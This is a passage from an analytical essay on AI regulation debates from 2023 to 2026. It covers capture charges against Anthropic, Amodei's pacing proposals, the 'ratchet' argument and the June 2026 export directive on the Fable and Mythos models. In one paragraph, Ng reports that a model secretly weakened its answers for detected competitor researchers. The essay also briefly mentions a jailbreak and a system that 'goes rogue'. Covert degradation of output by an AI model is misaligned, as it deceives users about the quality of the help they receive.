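Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, gave Ng a more personal reply in October 2023. He said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat to humanity, which is hard to explain if the threat is a story that big companies tell for profit. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that Hinton was helping those companies without meaning to. LeCun was casting Hinton as one of Yandle's Baptists, the sincere campaigners whom the theory requires. Hinton's departure shows that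 some people who warn of extinction are sincere, but it doesn't rule out that they are helping large companies.

A stronger objection comes from the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found that most heads of the big technology companies play down the risk of extinction. The chief executives of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, for instance, did not sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023. It would be odd for them to reassure the public if the industry's strategy were to frighten it. The charge is more plausible against particular companies, and by 2026 critics were making it mainly against Anthropic.

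### The case against Anthropic

David Sacks, an investor and Donald Trump's former AI czar, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. He repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, and *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the exchange that followed. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He said many of the rules it favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Sacks answered that any AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval.

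Amodei's defence works for paperwork, as the figures for SB 53 suggest. Sacks's point about queues is harder to answer, because delay can cost far more than compliance staff. An AI model loses much of its value once competitors catch up, so a few months in a queue could ruin a company even if the test were free. Kahn compared AI companies with restaurants, which face many rules and still number more than 3,000 in San Francisco. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it doesn't address the delay from testing each new model, since restaurants don't need a new inspection for every dish.

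Ng found more direct evidence in Anthropic's own conduct. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted developers' use of the model to build competing language models. Ng wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that Anthropic at first secretly weakened the model's answers to people it detected doing such research. After a backlash, the company began telling users when it did this, but it kept the restriction. Ng concluded that Anthropic had used "safety" arguments to hinder potential competitors. Anthropic had argued that it was unsafe for others to make advances in this area, and a company that believed this might well impose the same restriction. But the restriction served Anthropic's business whatever the reason, and the company did not need a regulator to impose it.

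Events in the same weeks were awkward for the theory. The US government put export controls on Fable and the related Mythos model, and Anthropic responded by disabling Fable for users worldwide. Ng thought the controls were a mistake, but also a predictable result of "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic could not control how the government responded to its warnings, and the resulting rule led it to shut down its own product.

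Ng's position had also become less absolute. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (early June 2026), he accepted that AI's ability to find software flaws posed "a legitimate risk" while defenders caught up, and he called a new White House order on frontier models a reasonable compromise. He feared that lobbyists would now be harder to resist because they could point to a real danger. He used hair braiding as an example of where that leads. Many US states require hundreds of hours of training before anyone may braid hair for money, and he would rather have no rules at all. The example is a fair illustration of overreaction to a tiny risk, but it is little help in deciding how to treat a large one.

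The dispute intensified in July over open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and some US officials were considering restrictions. On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The first version had 25 signatories, including Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google and OpenAI signed within days, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported, but Anthropic did not. Sacks and others took its absence as proof that it was protecting its business.

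Amodei answered in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would protect US laboratories from competition. He said it would not address his main worries, because it would restrict legitimate US businesses, which are unlikely to include terrorists. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that copy advanced models by training on their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

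Amodei's disagreement with the signatories was therefore narrower than the row suggested. They acknowledged in the letter that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can reliably recall a model after release. They claimed that wide access helps defenders, but Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers, particularly in biology, where an attacker might move quickly and a vaccine takes years. Applying the same test to open and closed models could still keep the most capable open models off the market, because a closed model that fails can go on sale with extra filters and monitoring, while an open-weight model that fails may have no acceptable form of release. Whether that would be capture or a sensible precaution depends on how dangerous those models are. Google and OpenAI gave up very little by signing the letter, and neither promised to open its best models.

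### The delay and the speed limit

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the main training of its next models by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

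In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors, and the government could block the release or even the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. In *AI: Reset to Zero*, the investor and newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) called part of this close to a "license to train". Andreessen had warned of something similar in 2023, before any leading company had asked for quite this much.

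A costly act is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have found it too expensive, and estimates of the cost vary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. That figure measures the benefit to safety, though, and a late product can hurt a company much more than it slows the technology. Investors didn't seem alarmed. In an earlier instalment of his newsletter, Parekh cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if the news raised the share price, the delay was not much of a sacrifice.

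Critics have called Anthropic's support for a slowdown both self-serving and too weak. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, interpreted Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September as an attempt to build a moat. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. He added that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay the sale. Häggström (2026), who wants AI development to stop, found a 14-day wait almost too small to discuss in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

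Anthropic accepts a two-week waiting period for itself and wants one of two or three months for everyone. A sincere company might do this because it can't slow down much alone without handing the lead to a less careful rival, but so might a scheming one that wants its rivals slowed too. The details of the proposal are more informative. A waiting period most affects whichever company has the newest and best model, so it would often restrict Anthropic before its followers. Passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Amodei also opposes most preemption of state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm, both of which a company looking for lenient rules would normally want.

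The power to block training is more worrying. Amodei wants a qualified agency to hold back models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic has spent years developing methods for judging this, and an agency short of expertise might adopt them. Its rivals would then have to meet a standard that Anthropic had largely written, even if Amodei is sincere about the danger.

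## The argument that government controls keep growing, tested against 2023 to 2026

Accelerationists think governments expand controls once they have them and seldom give them up. On this view, even a modest, sensible AI rule that imposes little burden in its first year may end up imposing a large one. This claimed tendency is called the ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

Suppose a rule costs $20 billion a year. If legislators have a 50% chance of repealing it each year, it lasts two years on average and costs $40 billion. If the chance is 2%, it lasts 50 years on average and costs $1 trillion, even if nobody ever tightens it. Two people who agree on what a rule does today can therefore disagree widely about L, the loss it causes, because they expect different things from politicians.

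### Social media, physics and China

Andreessen based his version of the argument on fights over social media moderation, which he had watched from Facebook's board. He accepted that every country bans some content, but wrote that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Once companies have a system for removing the worst posts, he argued, government agencies and activists demand that they use it on more and more speech. He expected the same pressure to restrict AI output, and thought the stakes would be higher because AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

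In his notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs objected that most of the people worried about AI are not the people who want speech codes. He added that if the possibility of abuse were reason enough to reject a rule, there could be no laws. Meta's later decision to end its American fact-checking programme, announced in January 2025, also counts against the claim of "inevitability". Pressure to restrict speech is real, but it can weaken when a government or a company's owners change their minds.

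Verdon objects to control itself, whether or not it expands. In a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he argued that concentrated AI is more dangerous than widespread AI, because a government or a few companies with far better systems could manipulate or dominate everyone else. He would rather have many competing systems keep one another in check.

*Leviathan Wakes*, a June 2026 newsletter by mtslive, made a similar safety argument. It argued that if one government-approved group builds very advanced AI in isolation, the group will have little real-world data to learn from, and humanity will have fewer well-behaved systems to help fight the group's system if it goes rogue. This is a good argument against a single state project. It is much weaker against a law requiring every company to test its models, because such a law leaves many companies in business. It also assumes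 that the other systems don't share the rogue one's faults.

The e/acc founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord also borrow from the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter in a flow of energy can arrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate more of it. They see life, markets and intelligence as products of this tendency, and in their 2022 notes they urge people to follow the "will of the universe" by building larger and smarter civilisations.

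But what nature tends towards need not be good. A wildfire dissipates a lot of energy, yet firefighters are right to put it out. Regulators obey the laws of thermodynamics too, so physics gives us no reason to side with the engineers against them. Even if the universe did tend towards ever more intelligence, that might not be good for humans, which is what people who fear extinction are worried about.

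Andreessen's case for speed is easier to defend. He expects AI to give every child a patient tutor, speed up the discovery of medicines and raise wages, and delaying any of these benefits is a loss. If a new drug would save 100,000 lives a year, approving it six months late means 50,000 people die who could have been saved. How much a rule would delay AI's benefits depends on its scope. A law that holds back a few of the most capable models doesn't stop hospitals and schools from using the ones they already have.

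He also called Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk", because he thinks the Chinese government wants to use the technology to control its population. He proposed winning the race the way Ronald Reagan won the Cold War. Competition with China is a reason to avoid rules that slow only American companies. But if the danger is that China will use American models, the competition is also a reason to restrict who may use them, and officials who want such restrictions can cite Andreessen's argument.

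### Whether governments take laws back

People who want precautions reply that legislators can repeal a rule that proves needless after losing a few years of progress, but failing to pass one that proves necessary could lead to extinction, which can't be reversed. So, they argue, legislators should lean towards passing the rule when the danger is very uncertain.

Accelerationists answer that legislators rarely repeal anything, and nuclear power is their best example. The US government authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, when it approved four reactors. The two at Vogtle in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. The owners of the other two, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up licensing, 46 years after the gap in approvals began.

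Regulation explains only part of this. American utilities were cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Under a powerful state, France built more than 50 reactors, most of them in the same decades.

Still, the nuclear case weakens the claim that a bad law is easy to undo. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that extra air pollution from replacement power killed about 1,100 people a year. Reopening the plants would not bring those people back. But Germany can still change its energy policy, whereas no one would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction. AI laws should probably include an expiry date, so that they lapse unless legislators renew them.

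### From Biden's order to the spring of 2026

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies training models above a compute threshold to report the training and share their safety test results with the government. Ng objected to rules based on this kind of threshold. The order gave officials no power to block a release.

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. In the podcast passages reproduced in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Horowitz complained that Biden's White House believed startups would not matter and only a few companies could build big models. The Republican platform promised to repeal the "dangerous executive order". (The two investors had other grievances as well, including the refusal of the regulator Gary Gensler to meet them about cryptocurrency.)

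After the election, Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden officials had told him the government would completely control AI through a few large companies and that funding AI startups was pointless. Former officials dispute this. If he remembers correctly, some people in the White House wanted the cartel he feared. But they never made it policy, and Biden's order did not limit the number of AI companies.

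Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. AEI's *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) welcomed the repeal, arguing that the order had threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture. The order had lasted less than 15 months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that government controls keep growing. However, a president can revoke an executive order alone but would need Congress to repeal a law.

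The administration then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* describes a December 2025 order in which Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and moved to withhold broadband funding from states whose laws he considered onerous. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by February 2026, White House officials weighing a decision on AI regularly called Andreessen's firm before any other outsider.

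Anthropic's Mythos changed the Trump administration's mind within weeks, because the model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials saw a threat to national security. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials also began discussing a formal review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked under Biden. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

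Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block Mythos and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened its relations with the government. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that the plan fell through hours beforehand, after a top adviser and some technology executives objected. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly lobbied against the order. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks told Trump that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice, and that a later president could easily make it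 compulsory.

The order Trump signed on 2 June contained a clause meant to prevent that. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) quotes the clause, under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Companies could voluntarily submit frontier models during a 30-day window, according to *A Tap on the Brakes?* (German Marshall Fund, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treated this as a victory for accelerationists. Wayne Crews, in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, also praised the rejection of licensing. But he worried about the government's growing role in deciding which models count as frontier models and which companies are "trusted partners", and ten days later that worry looked well founded.

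### What the government restricted in June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safety controls. According to Masnick (2026), the tip came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors.

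The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never used the power so broadly.

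| | What people lost | Legal basis | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All access, for every customer | Export control directive, probably under the 2018 Act | 12 to 30 June, with access returning from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | All access, for every customer | The same directive | 12 to 26 June for some trusted US organisations, 30 June for others |
| GPT-5.6 | A full public launch | A government request, with no published order | Still in force at the end of June |

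The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, gives the terms on which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on the release of Mythos, Fable and future models. The restriction lasted 18 days, but Lutnick announced no end date for the cooperation. This is a small example of what the ratchet predicts, because an arrangement made during an emergency remained after the emergency ended.

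On the public evidence, the directive was an overreaction. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, and that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, removing a product used by hundreds of millions of people prevented almost no harm. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, however, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. But even a serious jailbreak would not by itself explain why the letter contained no specifics and the company got only verbal evidence.

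### Fear, or the lack of rules

Accelerationists can fairly say they predicted this. The libertarian policy analyst Adam Thierer said in a Politico report of 15 June that it was now clear that government vetting of advanced models was "not voluntary at all" (excerpted in R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). Then, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as a sign that the policy reached beyond Anthropic. Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but said "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

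Supporters of regulation argue that without a law for dangerous models, governments will still act when a model alarms them, using whatever powers they have. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue one-off private directives. Anthropic said it wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

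The legal basis of the directive favours this second explanation. Sacks and his allies stopped the May order because they feared it would grow into licensing, but Commerce apparently relied on a 2018 law that had nothing to do with voluntary testing, so blocking the order did not stop officials from using this power. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argued that sufficiently capable models turn even opponents of regulation into regulators. Trump's officials had mocked AI safety for a year before a single model changed their behaviour.

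A new law would help only if it limited what officials can do. Congress could require a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, but Commerce could still send secret letters unless Congress restricted that power too. A badly written licensing law might have given the same officials another way to take Fable off the market. Accelerationists can also point out that Commerce stretched a law about exports and weapons to cover a commercial chatbot, which is better evidence that government controls keep growing than anything in Biden's order.

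Masnick reported that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump did it. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* mocked accelerationists for helping to bring about what they had opposed. Thierer was more consistent, and objected to officials pulling models from the market regardless of which company the officials disliked.

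### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Thierer also suspected that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The two sides had been fighting since the winter over the terms of Anthropic's Pentagon contract, not the danger of AI. The contract ruled out using Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American company, according to Techdirt's *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy*. The label barred military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

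Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the designation. She wrote that the government was punishing the company for publicly criticising its position, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The administration appealed.

In this case the company wanted more limits on AI and the government wanted fewer, so it shouldn't be counted as an overreaction to AI risk. It does support the more general fear that officials will use any power over AI companies to reward friends and punish enemies, which is a reason to prefer published rules to private letters.

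It is harder to say whether the June directive was also retaliation. Just Security noted that the government never explained why it had singled out Anthropic, and the earlier dispute makes suspicion reasonable. But the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were also worried about the models themselves, since they had no similar dispute with OpenAI.

### The September accord, Europe and Britain

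The next federal step was a milder, voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December officials added deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

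An accelerationist could see a ratchet here, since general promises gained deadlines in about two months. But the promises are far weaker than the power Commerce used in June, and so far no company needs a licence to release a model. Since 2023, federal control has risen under Biden, fallen in 2025, risen sharply for a few weeks in June and then partly fallen again. It has followed officials' sense of the danger more closely than any steady upward trend.

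The European Union is a better test because it has a binding law. Its AI Act has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025 and has imposed duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Heavier duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028. The proposal suggests that regulators don't always seek more control, though the postponed duties would remain law.

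Britain has yet to pass a general AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but it then repeatedly delayed a bill.
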